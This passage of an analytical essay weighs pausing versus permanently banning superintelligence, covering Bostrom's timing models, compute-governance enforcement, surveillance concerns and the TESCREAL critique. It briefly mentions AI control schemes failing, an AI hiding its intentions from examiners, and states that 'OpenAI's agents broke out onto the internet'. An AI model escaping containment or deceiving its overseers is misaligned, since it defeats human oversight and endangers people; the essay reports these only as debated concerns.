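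That is far from showing that anyone will live longer. The patients were about 67 on average, TechSpot reports, and researchers tracked them for only 12 weeks. They were also seriously ill, so a drug that eased their disease could make their blood look younger without slowing ageing in a healthy person. In July, Zhavoronkov had said that TNIK looked like a longevity target but that his company needed "multiple experiments" to prove it. A review of anti-ageing drugs, *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, finds limited clinical evidence that any drug slows ageing in humans and warns against treating a change in biomarkers as an improvement in health.

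Success could also fall far short of what Bostrom has in mind. Zhavoronkov has talked about the value of adding three years to everyone's life. That would be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine, but it is about 0.2% of the 1,360 extra years in Bostrom's basic model. The results so far are good evidence that tools can help with diseases of old age, but they provide almost no evidence about whether people using them could eventually cure ageing.

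### Alexander's forecast

Aguirre's plan assumes that civilisation can afford to wait. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted this in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, written after a 2023 debate about pausing AI. He expected a future without AI to be "short and grim". Most likely, he thought, people would kill themselves with synthetic biology. Otherwise he expected several trends to impoverish the world and weaken its institutions:

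- technological and economic stagnation;
- rising totalitarianism and mob rule;
- collapsing birth rates;
- "dysgenics", the disputed idea that people's inherited abilities are declining because of who has the most children.

Alexander didn't usually worry about these trends, because he thought they would take a few generations to become critical and expected new technology to change everything before then. The only technologies he knew of that could do this were AI and genetic enhancement, and he thought enhancement was even easier to ban than AI. He put the chance of death or severe decline within a century at more than 50% without AI, and the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%.

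These numbers are hard to compare. The 50% includes futures in which countries become poor and badly governed, which people can recover from. Alexander also gave no calculation for either figure. His forecast was about a world without AI, and Aguirre's tools might relieve some of the stagnation. *Engineering the future* quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models no bigger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". The tools would help less against totalitarianism, and a government could use them to watch its citizens.

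*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the general rule that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else combined, and tends to raise it otherwise. The rule seems to favour speed on Alexander's figures, but a short delay would expose people to only a small part of the other dangers, because they build up gradually. Suppose his 50% is spread evenly over the century and every bad outcome is as bad as extinction. A delay that cut the danger from AI from 20% to 10% would then be worthwhile if it lasted less than about 17 years. If the trends take generations to become critical, as he believed, the delay could be longer. He similarly wrote that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of collapse.

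Elmore replied that Alexander should consider the possibility that nobody ever solves alignment. In that case, superintelligence couldn't rescue civilisation from its other problems, and people would have to deal with them without it, however grim the forecast.

### Dangers that AI would bring forward

Bostrom also expects the danger from other technologies to grow, and wants superintelligence partly to protect against it. But AI could create some of that danger itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the challenges that very rapid AI progress would bring.

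*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) explains how this could happen even if every AI system refused to help terrorists. The post argues that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that ordinary research will probably show how within a century. If AI lets biologists do a hundred years of research in ten, a malicious scientist could have that knowledge by 2036. The world might then be no more dangerous than it would have been in 2126 without AI, but governments would have had far less time to prepare.

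One commenter objected that a state with a modest budget could probably have engineered such a pathogen decades ago, so AI would mainly add to the danger from terrorists. Another said the argument assumed that AI would speed up biology but not the work of managing its risks. In computer security, for example, a developer can let defenders use a powerful new model to fix flaws before attackers get access to it. This may work less well in biology, because people can't update their immune systems as quickly as their software. A third commenter suggested steering AI towards defence, such as monitoring for new pathogens, which would apply Bostrom's own principle of differential development.

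The post's argument also counts against tool AI. Tools that help biologists cure diseases would bring dangerous knowledge closer too, and there would be no superintelligence to deal with it later. Aguirre recognises that AI could give criminals the equivalent of a loyal team of chemists, and he would restrict the release of powerful systems. His answer to whether people can manage tool AI is "a clear...maybe".

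Waiting for superintelligence to remove the danger also has a drawback because, according to the post, an AI could prevent every engineered plague only if it controlled what every scientist could do. People who want both complete protection and human control of the future, as Altman and Brockman seem to, may have to give up some of one to get the other.

### Speed, scale or kind

If people could eventually do everything a superintelligence could, giving it up would only delay the hoped-for future. *Astronomical Waste* implies that even a ten-thousand-year delay would hardly matter. But a much shorter delay would matter a great deal to someone with a fatal disease who won't live to receive a cure in 2090.

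The loss of scale could be much larger. A mind copied into a computer and run a thousand times faster than a brain might count as a superintelligence, so a strict ban would probably have to cover such minds. By Bostrom's estimates, a future without digital minds could hold only about a million-billionth as many people at a time. Someone who judges a future by its total number of possible lives would see this as losing almost everything, but on a person-affecting view it might not be a loss at all. Rules that allowed digital minds to run at human speed would recover much of the difference, but the speed limit would need enforcement.

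Other goods may depend on having minds greater than ours. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. asked why people couldn't accept a future of more than ten thousand years in which humans remained the most intelligent species on Earth and everyone died within about a century of being born. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had asked thought such a future was undesirable, or at least not the best possible. But H.F.'s world also lacked significant life extension and narrow AI much better than today's. A society could give up superintelligence and still pursue both, so their dislike of that world doesn't show how much they would miss superintelligence itself.

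Making humans smarter might supply some of what a future without superintelligence would lack, but probably not minds as far beyond ours as Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. They would presumably still regret the lack of such minds even if ordinary doctors had cured every disease. McKibben, who thinks people in rich countries already have enough, would not regret it, and Kingsnorth would be relieved.

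## Could a pause become permanent, and could a permanent ban hold?

If governments began a temporary halt and never ended it, McKibben and Kingsnorth could get the world they prefer without persuading others to give up superintelligence permanently. Bostrom fears that outcome. People who want a permanent ban worry instead that it would not last, because cheaper computing would make it harder to enforce every year.

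### How a short pause could last

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing lists fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In one, a pause expected to be brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He thinks this is less likely if officials impose the pause for technical reasons, since they can lift it when their assessment changes. It is more likely after a mass campaign that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence, because a politician who wanted to end the pause would then have to defend something voters found shameful.

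In a 2023 essay on indefinite pauses, Matthew Barnett looked for precedents. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. In the United States, building a nuclear plant stayed legal, but regulation became so strict that capacity has barely grown since 1990. But biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. Barnett put the chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. That range is a personal judgement, and the precedents don't narrow it much. The German case fits Bostrom's point about stigma, because a strong anti-nuclear movement had already won a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power.

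A pause could also continue because the people in charge always have a reason to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting it off at the edge of the cold water. He adds that this could happen even if nobody were inconsistent, if the decision always belonged to people who were neither very old nor very sick. They would have time to wait, and by the time they didn't, younger people would have replaced them.

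This effect could be large under Bostrom's own formula. Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, and the risk falls by 1% of its value each year. For the whole population, with the model's death rate of 2.5% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. But if the decision-makers are always about 45, have a death rate of about 0.3% a year, and consider only their own life expectancy, they would wait until the risk was below 18%, which would take roughly a century. If the risk fell by 10% a year instead, they would wait about 30 years. A century-long delay therefore depends on slow progress in safety as well as on who decides.

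Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom's paper compares a pause by the leading developer, a moratorium by one government and an international prohibition.

| Who pauses | What tends to end the pause | Risk that it becomes permanent |
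|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, which uses up its lead on extra precautions | Competitors catch up | Low |
| One government, for every developer in its territory | A change of policy, or pressure from progress abroad | Higher, especially after a campaign against AI |
| Most or all countries, by agreement | A joint decision, or the agreement's collapse | Highest, because nobody is free to continue elsewhere |

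The pauses least likely to become permanent are also very short. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. An agreement that lasts for decades has to prevent outsiders from catching up, and then no competitor can force its members to reconsider.

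Bostrom suggests a smaller agreement in which the United States and China would both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would be unlikely to lead to a permanent ban, but it would not provide the decades that MIRI's researchers think alignment may need.

Ending a long pause could also be dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving while large training runs stopped, developers could make a sudden leap as soon as the pause ended, a problem researchers call an overhang. Barnett pointed out that a society that saw the leap coming might refuse to end the pause, and that the leap would get larger the longer it refused. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would reduce the problem by restricting research on algorithms too, but that requires much more intrusive enforcement.

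### Does "until proven safe" mean "never"?

Dean Ball opposed the 2025 Statement, arguing that nobody can show superintelligence to be safe without building it. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate, he said researchers would have to build "at least big parts of it" and study them in a confined setting. A ban that covered this work would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it, while a ban that exempted the work would give some approved institution a monopoly on building superintelligence. Ball called that arrangement "the worst possible way to build superintelligence" in his original post, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*.

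The Statement requires scientific consensus, a lower standard than proof. Mowshowitz, who signed it, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would require developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with other technologies.

Tegmark used nuclear reactors to explain how this could work before construction. He said a company must show by calculation, before it starts building, that its design would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers work out that figure from physics and the failure rates of tested parts. Ball replied that aviation regulators also ask for evidence about particular parts, such as turbines, and that he couldn't see what the equivalent would be for a system that does almost everything. He has a point about today's models, since nobody can divide their behaviour into components with known failure rates. His objection would be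 weaker for AI designed to be checked, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, but nobody has built such a system at the necessary scale.

Theory can already provide reasons not to build something. Tegmark said that he and three students had analysed a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, and that control failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. Justifying a decision to go ahead is harder, because the calculation would have to describe the real system accurately, including whatever its designers had overlooked.

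Researchers could also test their methods on weaker systems. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, training below 10²² operations would need no permission, and developers could train systems between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is that the research field has a record, over years, of solving alignment problems. But Scher and colleagues also expect far harder problems to appear only in very capable systems, at a stage when people could not recover from a failure. If so, success with weaker systems would leave open whether the methods work on very capable ones.

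Scher and colleagues end their list of possible conditions with a globally monitored project that develops AI "with due caution", which is close to the approved institution Ball predicted. They think the alternative is worse, because without a halt, between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. Ball fears a government monopoly more. Both sides expect somebody to build and test dangerous systems before anyone can know they are safe, but they disagree about whom to trust with that work.

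"Until proven safe" therefore means "never" if the proof has to be complete before anyone builds anything more capable than today's AI. It needn't mean "never" if developers may proceed in small steps and gather evidence at each one, though they would then have to predict each system's behavior from evidence about the one before it. Barnett doubted that a strict standard of proof could be met in decades, or even centuries, because an AI might hide its intentions from the people examining it. Tegmark spoke of building superintelligence safely in 20 years instead of recklessly in three. Neither showed how he arrived at his timescale.

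### More conditions than alignment

Ball also predicted that the list of harms to rule out would grow. He said he would not worry about the results if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But if unions and other interest groups voted on whether a model might destroy jobs, they could block one that was good for the world. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He had spoken to many of the Statement's first signatories and found that their reasons differed. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared losing control of AI, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders feared for human dignity. Progress on alignment would address only the fear of losing control.

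The Statement also requires strong public support, which adds another possible veto. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had both scientific consensus on its safety and public support. Vaccines and passenger aircraft have come close, but only after people had used them for years.

But there are good reasons for a longer list. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed instructions would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. If everyone could use one, some people would do great harm with it. Its makers could avoid both problems by giving it fixed values and letting it refuse orders, but any moral error in those values might then be permanent. Solving alignment would therefore make questions about power and ethics more urgent. Scher and colleagues expect world leaders to want at least several years to deal with problems such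 as misuse, concentrated power and mass unemployment, even if researchers solve alignment quickly.

Suppose people work on all of these conditions at the same time, and each takes 20 years on average to meet, with an equal chance of success every year. The expected wait is 20 years with one condition, just over 40 with four, and about 54 with eight, so doubling the number of conditions less than doubles the wait. But if even one condition is impossible to meet, the halt never ends.

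A pause that lasts until moral philosophy is settled might never end, since philosophers have been arguing for more than two thousand years. Engineers might eventually meet a more modest condition, that people can still correct a superintelligence's values after its launch. Anyone who wants a pause to end has a reason to prefer conditions like the second, even if the first would protect better against moral error.

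### Why a ban gets harder to enforce

Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. Their proposed agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the trend continued, one chip could do the work of sixteen after about two and a half years.

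Computation also gets cheaper. Barnett cited a long-run trend in which its price halves every two to three years, and in 2023 he estimated that 10²⁴ operations cost around $1 million. If both trends continued, training a system with the same abilities would cost about $1,000 after five years and about $1 after ten. If only hardware improved, it would still cost about $60,000 after ten years, which is too much for most individuals but easily affordable for a small company or a criminal gang.

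These figures are extrapolations, and a ban would change the trends. Researchers who could not run large experiments would probably find fewer improvements. But a single invention can also bring a large gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. They admit that if the usual trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

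This is why they would restrict research as well as chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the relevant work. Governments would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The group is small compared with everyone who owns a computer, but a researcher needs only a good idea and a laptop, which uses too little electricity to reveal the work.

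A ban would also be easier to enforce if it began before anyone had trained a dangerous system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once such a system exists, governments would have to concentrate on how people run existing models, and limits on training would matter less. Running a model is harder to control than training one, because people can copy the model file and running it takes much less computation.

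### The surveillance problem

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to suppress the physics, but other scientists would rediscover it. If governments confiscated the materials, people would hide some. Even in the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

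Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, countries can't reliably cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

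General protection against black balls would require real-time worldwide surveillance. Bostrom illustrated it with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around the neck. Computers would analyse the recordings, and officers could send police or a drone if they saw something suspicious. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call Bostrom's hypothesis the most dramatic sign yet of where an "uncritical embrace of security logics" may lead. In his paper's conclusion, Bostrom claims only a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance, one that other reasons might outweigh. That makes his argument more careful, but a permanent ban would still be just as hard to enforce without the tags.

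Barnett used Bostrom's scenario to argue against an indefinite pause. He thought that keeping one for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he was unsure. *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly argues that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. The danger is real, but governments and voters could also let the ban lapse, and many would probably choose that over surveillance by wearable cameras.

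### Watching data centres instead of people

Training the most capable AI is still closer to making a real nuclear weapon, which takes rare material and large facilities, than to making a bomb from glass and a battery. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that governments can realistically control computing power. The amount used to train leading systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and so much computation needs buildings full of specialised chips. Inspectors can look for the buildings, and governments can track the chips from the few companies able to make them, without watching what people do at home. Bostrom's own paper recommends targeted measures of this kind for biology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else would need the machines.

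The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* objects that AI depends on data, algorithms and talent as well as chips, that these are spread across the world economy, and that nobody can inspect a model the way they can inspect a reactor. This is a good argument against relying on chip controls alone, but a developer still needs all of these inputs, so controlling one of them can be enough to stop development while it remains scarce.

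*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least developed. Inspectors can already detect large data centres from their electricity use or heat, but they can't tell AI training from climate modelling by electricity use alone. Software has identified training runs with 95% accuracy when data centres cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to deceive it. Meters built into the chips would be more reliable, but according to one estimate Ansari cites, they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

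If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, developers would by then need about 400 to 6,500 times less computation for the same result. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated, so governments may lose their best chance to install the meters before engineers finish designing them.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who include PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine technical limits on chips with tracking and regulation. Ansari describes one part as a tamper-proof cap that stops a chip after a set number of operations. Governments could presumably raise this cap later, so the cap would suit a temporary halt better than a permanent ban.

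One reader of *AI 2040* proposed dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which would give other countries years to stop anyone who tried to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. Dismantling would require less surveillance than keeping them, but the protection would weaken as people relearned how to make chips, unless governments kept destroying rebuilt factories.

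### Keeping the ban for centuries

Yudkowsky and Soares point to the record on nuclear weapons, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a treaty militarily. No country has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945, which is encouraging for a delay. But nine countries now have the bomb, and a single superintelligence might be enough to kill everyone, so the nuclear record is less encouraging for a permanent ban.

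Yudkowsky and Soares expect fear to keep governments compliant, but that fear would have to last through many changes of government and through progress in alignment research. If research reduced the danger from near certainty to 5%, a government that had obeyed the ban out of fear might decide that the benefits were worth the risk. Scher and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Research that makes superintelligence safer brings the end of a conditional halt closer, but it gives countries a stronger reason to cheat on a permanent ban.

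## Do AI safety advocates and accelerationists want the same future?

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and thinks the best-known advocates of a temporary ban hope for the same future as the companies they oppose. Torres developed this criticism with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI. In 2023 the two coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven linked ideologies that they say drive the race to build AGI, and in 2024 they published the full argument in the journal *First Monday*. If they are right, many campaigners for a pause want the same future as accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and disagree with them only about how and when to get there.

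### Seven ideologies in one word

The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, the use of technology to overcome human limits;
- extropianism, the libertarian strain of transhumanism that flourished on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's old email list;
- singularitarianism, the belief that AI will soon improve itself until it far surpasses people;
- cosmism, which in the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's modern version looks forward to spreading through space and re-engineering the universe;
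- rationalism, the community around LessWrong that tries to reason better;
- effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good;
- longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres invented the word to save space. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a 2023 discussion, Torres explains that they could hardly mention Bostrom in their paper without listing most of these movements, because he had joined the extropians, expected a singularity and helped found longtermism. Repeating such lists for one person after another made the paper unmanageable.

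### The paper's argument

As Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it, the argument has four main steps:

1. The ideologies share people and money. Many people belong to several of the movements. Billionaires drawn to the ideologies or their vision of the future, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, have given tens of billions of dollars.
2. They descend from eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to improve humanity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. A second wave in the 1990s hoped to get results within one generation through genetic engineering. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this tradition, and say the old prejudices about race, disability and intelligence are still common in it.
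3. They promise a utopia that people would reach through AGI. An AGI with the right values could solve all of humanity's problems, while one with the wrong values would probably destroy it. Leading figures think the possible benefits are worth the risk.
4. The attempt harms people now. Nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Building one also uses enormous resources, and the environmental damage and unsafe results fall hardest on marginalised groups. By talking about extinction, companies can present themselves as protecting humanity and avoid answering for this.

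Gebru and Torres want developers to build well-defined systems for particular purposes instead of AGI. They accept that many people working towards AGI don't hold these ideologies, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race.

### History and morality

There is good evidence that the movements overlap. Most of the seven labels have applied to both Yudkowsky and Bostrom at some time, and both have been open about this.

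Transhumanism is also linked to eugenics. Globaia notes in a guide to the paper that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. It also mentions 1996 messages in which leading extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote a racist message to the extropians' mailing list that year and apologised for it in 2023.

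But a movement's origins don't determine whether its aims are wrong. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed correlation and regression, statistical methods that AI researchers use every day. Marie Stopes, who opened Britain's first birth-control clinic, was a eugenicist too. People judge statistics and contraception by what they do today, and the moral case against enhancement also needs a reason that still applies.

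Torres expects voluntary enhancement to restrict freedom in practice, even though modern transhumanists, unlike many earlier eugenicists, would let individuals choose. McKibben similarly feared that parents would feel pressure to upgrade their children. This concern applies directly to Yudkowsky, who wants people to use a halt to make some humans more intelligent.

The claim that these ideologies drive the race is harder to judge, but they help explain how it began. According to *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI and persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley to support it. Yudkowsky's warnings may even have helped, since ambitious people learned from them how powerful AI could be. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the warnings "intoxicating" as well as alarming.

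The ideologies explain less about why the race continues. Torres cites an estimate that the race would cost about $1.5 trillion in 2025 alone, whereas the sympathetic billionaires had given tens of billions. Investors spend that much because they expect a return. Governments have their own reasons. Farrell reports that prominent Biden administration officials expected AI to start improving itself soon and wanted this to happen on America's terms rather than China's.

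The harm AI does to people now doesn't depend on this history. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot is just as harmful whether its developers hoped to settle other galaxies or to make money.

Gebru and Torres's point about testing resembles Dean Ball's objection to the 2025 Statement. But Ball concluded that the demand for proof was unworkable, while Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody should build a system that can't be tested. Their alternative is close to Aguirre's tool AI, even though Globaia's guide lists the institute Aguirre cofounded among the longtermist organisations. People in the same network can evidently disagree about what to build.

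### One future on two timetables

The part of the criticism that matters most to the choice between a pause and a permanent ban is its comparison of accelerationists with "doomers", people who expect AI to kill everyone. In the 2023 discussion, Torres said that the two groups differ mainly in how likely they think that outcome is. Both imagine a future in which people become digital, live forever and colonise space. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its page about the paper, as saying that the visions of effective altruists and "effective accelerationists" are "more or less identical".

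Torres applied this to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a 2025 Truthdig response to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Torres, the book's title leaves out an important condition, because they mean that everyone will die if anyone builds it soon. Torres quotes the line "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic" from a 2024 MIRI report.

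Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using "extinction" in an unusual sense. Terminal extinction means that our species dies out, while final extinction means that it also leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres thinks they care only about preventing final extinction and would accept the end of *Homo sapiens* if something better took its place. Humanity would then disappear whether or not people could control superintelligence, which is one of Torres's reasons for wanting a permanent ban.

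Some of the remarks that Torres quotes support this reading. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't concerned about a better organism replacing him, but that "the organism won't be better". In another conversation he said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to create godlike minds that cared about each other and had fun, though he added that people don't face this choice. He had written something similar in 2000. He has also questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once people could have enhanced ones. If everyone decided it wasn't, there would be no new generation of ordinary humans.

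But these remarks don't show that he wants to eliminate anyone. In the same conversation about children, he saw a case for letting people already alive choose eternal youth without changing their brains. When he suggested that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park, he had just described a happy future of "beings of light" living in computers, so he was probably imagining that people had changed and moved, not that they had been killed.

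A species could end this way without anybody dying. Kass and Kingsnorth would presumably still regard that as a terrible loss, and people who want to remain human deserve a say in whether it happens. But it would be very different from the massacre the book warns about. Torres calls the outcome "the same either way", and the species would end in both cases, but only the massacre would kill the people in it.

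Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their hopes from readers, and says they want superintelligence as quickly as possible once they know how to control it. They mostly keep these hopes to their book's website, but they state them openly there. They also seem to be in less of a hurry than Torres suggests, since they would welcome another eighty years without superintelligence. In Bostrom's basic model, only about 14% of people now alive would survive that long. An accelerationist who hopes to live forever would probably die during the wait, so even if both sides want the same future, they disagree about who should get to see it.

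### Becker's attack on the future itself

The science writer Adam Becker thinks both sides believe in a fantasy. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes what he calls the "ideology of technological salvation", the belief that if people can align AI and avert the apocalypse, technology will take care of everything else. According to Farrell's review, Becker thinks people can understand their real political choices only by accepting physical limits. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* reports that he considers an ever-growing society in space both implausible and morally troubling. Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* notes that Becker's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

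Becker argues more convincingly against the hope of settling space than against the warning about superintelligence. Wood (2025), in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, agrees with much of what Becker writes about technology billionaires, including their naivety about settling other planets. But Wood objects that Becker assumes superintelligence would require a complete copy of the human brain. Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, so slow progress in brain scanning doesn't show that people are safe. OpenAI's agents broke out onto the internet, and nobody had copied a brain to build them. An AI could also be dangerous on Earth without being able to settle other galaxies.

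Wood also complains that Becker uses people's other failings to dismiss their warnings about AI. Bostrom has made shocking statements about race, and Musk is too optimistic about making Mars habitable, but neither fact shows that AI is safe.

### Replies to the acronym

James Hughes, who had argued in *Citizen Cyborg* that governments should provide enhancements to everyone, replied to Gebru and Torres before their paper came out. He and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, published *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* in 2023. They shared some of the criticisms of the ideologies and of the rich people associated with them. But they thought Gebru and Torres connected people and institutions the way conspiracy theorists do, and ignored the progressive wing of each philosophy. They feared that condemning all seven philosophies together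 would discourage people from thinking about humanity's future just as new technologies made it urgent. Hughes and Sennesh were still arguing against the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

It is unfair to call the 2024 paper a "conspiracy theory", because it traces public connections and acknowledges that many people in the race don't hold these views. But the acronym does leave out differences among the views it groups together. For example, the publicly provided enhancement that Hughes himself supports is very different from what the libertarian extropians wanted.

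Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, finds some use for the label “TESCREAL”. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but both expect the future to become very strange very quickly and think minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Outsiders can miss such shared assumptions, though, because the two sides rarely mention them.

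Brennan thinks Torres wrongly attributes the assumptions behind a debate to everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist might worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Brennan also thinks Torres exaggerates the influence of strange thought experiments, when few people act on them. Effective altruist funders, for example, generally divide their money between people alive now and future generations.

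Torres once proposed "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies and disabled people who depend on technology. The question is fair, but it doesn't show whether Torres is right about other people's goals. Brennan also points out that a moratorium on AI research, which Torres supports, would probably need some threat of force behind it. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for accepting such a threat.

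Gebru has sometimes relied on association, as these replies describe. In May 2023, Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) quotes Gebru's response that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with TESCREAL. But a scientist can cite Bostrom on the dangers of AI while rejecting his hopes for it. Bengio's later remark about advancing safely toward superintelligence is better evidence that he might want superintelligence someday, but it doesn't show that he wants a posthuman future.

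Wood offers himself as a counterexample in *Against Contractionism*, which he wrote for Mindplex Magazine after it published an interview with Torres. He calls himself a transhumanist but rejects longtermism, because he wants technology to help people who are alive today. Barnett also puts living people first, although he wants AI sooner and Wood wants more caution. Both cases show that a person can hold some of the seven ideologies without holding them all. But Wood still hopes people will use technology to reach much higher levels of health and intelligence, so he is a weaker counterexample to the claim about a shared goal.

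Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, still treats the seven ideologies as one movement, which it dates to the early 1990s. According to the entry, the movement believes that utopia is probably impossible without AGI, so humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure its makers can control it. This describes the founders of some AI companies, but not the people at MIRI who want to stop them.

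### Who shares the hope

Even opponents of AI safety advocates find it hard to treat them as one group. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who cofounded Mechanize, respond to people who say their work will destroy the world. They say they found no standard argument or text that unites the community, so they replied to its central figure, Yudkowsky. But Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of his and Soares's book, describes MIRI as increasingly isolated within the field Yudkowsky founded. These disagreements are mostly about the danger and what to do about it, so they don't show how many people share Yudkowsky's hopes for the future.

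What people have said about their own goals is better evidence:

| | Hope for a posthuman future | Other main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Want AI soon | Goertzel and Andreessen | Investors seeking a return, and officials who want to stay ahead of China |
| Want a halt or a ban | Yudkowsky and Soares | PauseAI, to prevent catastrophe; Sanders, to keep power from a few companies; Kingsnorth, to resist the replacement of nature and God |

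Gebru and Torres are largely right about the people in the table's left column, who include some of the most influential people on each side. Yudkowsky did more than anyone to start the field of AI safety, and MIRI's researchers have written some of the most detailed plans for a halt. Their claim is wrong about the campaign as a whole, because many of its leaders and supporters, including Torres, either don't want a posthuman future or have given no sign of wanting one.

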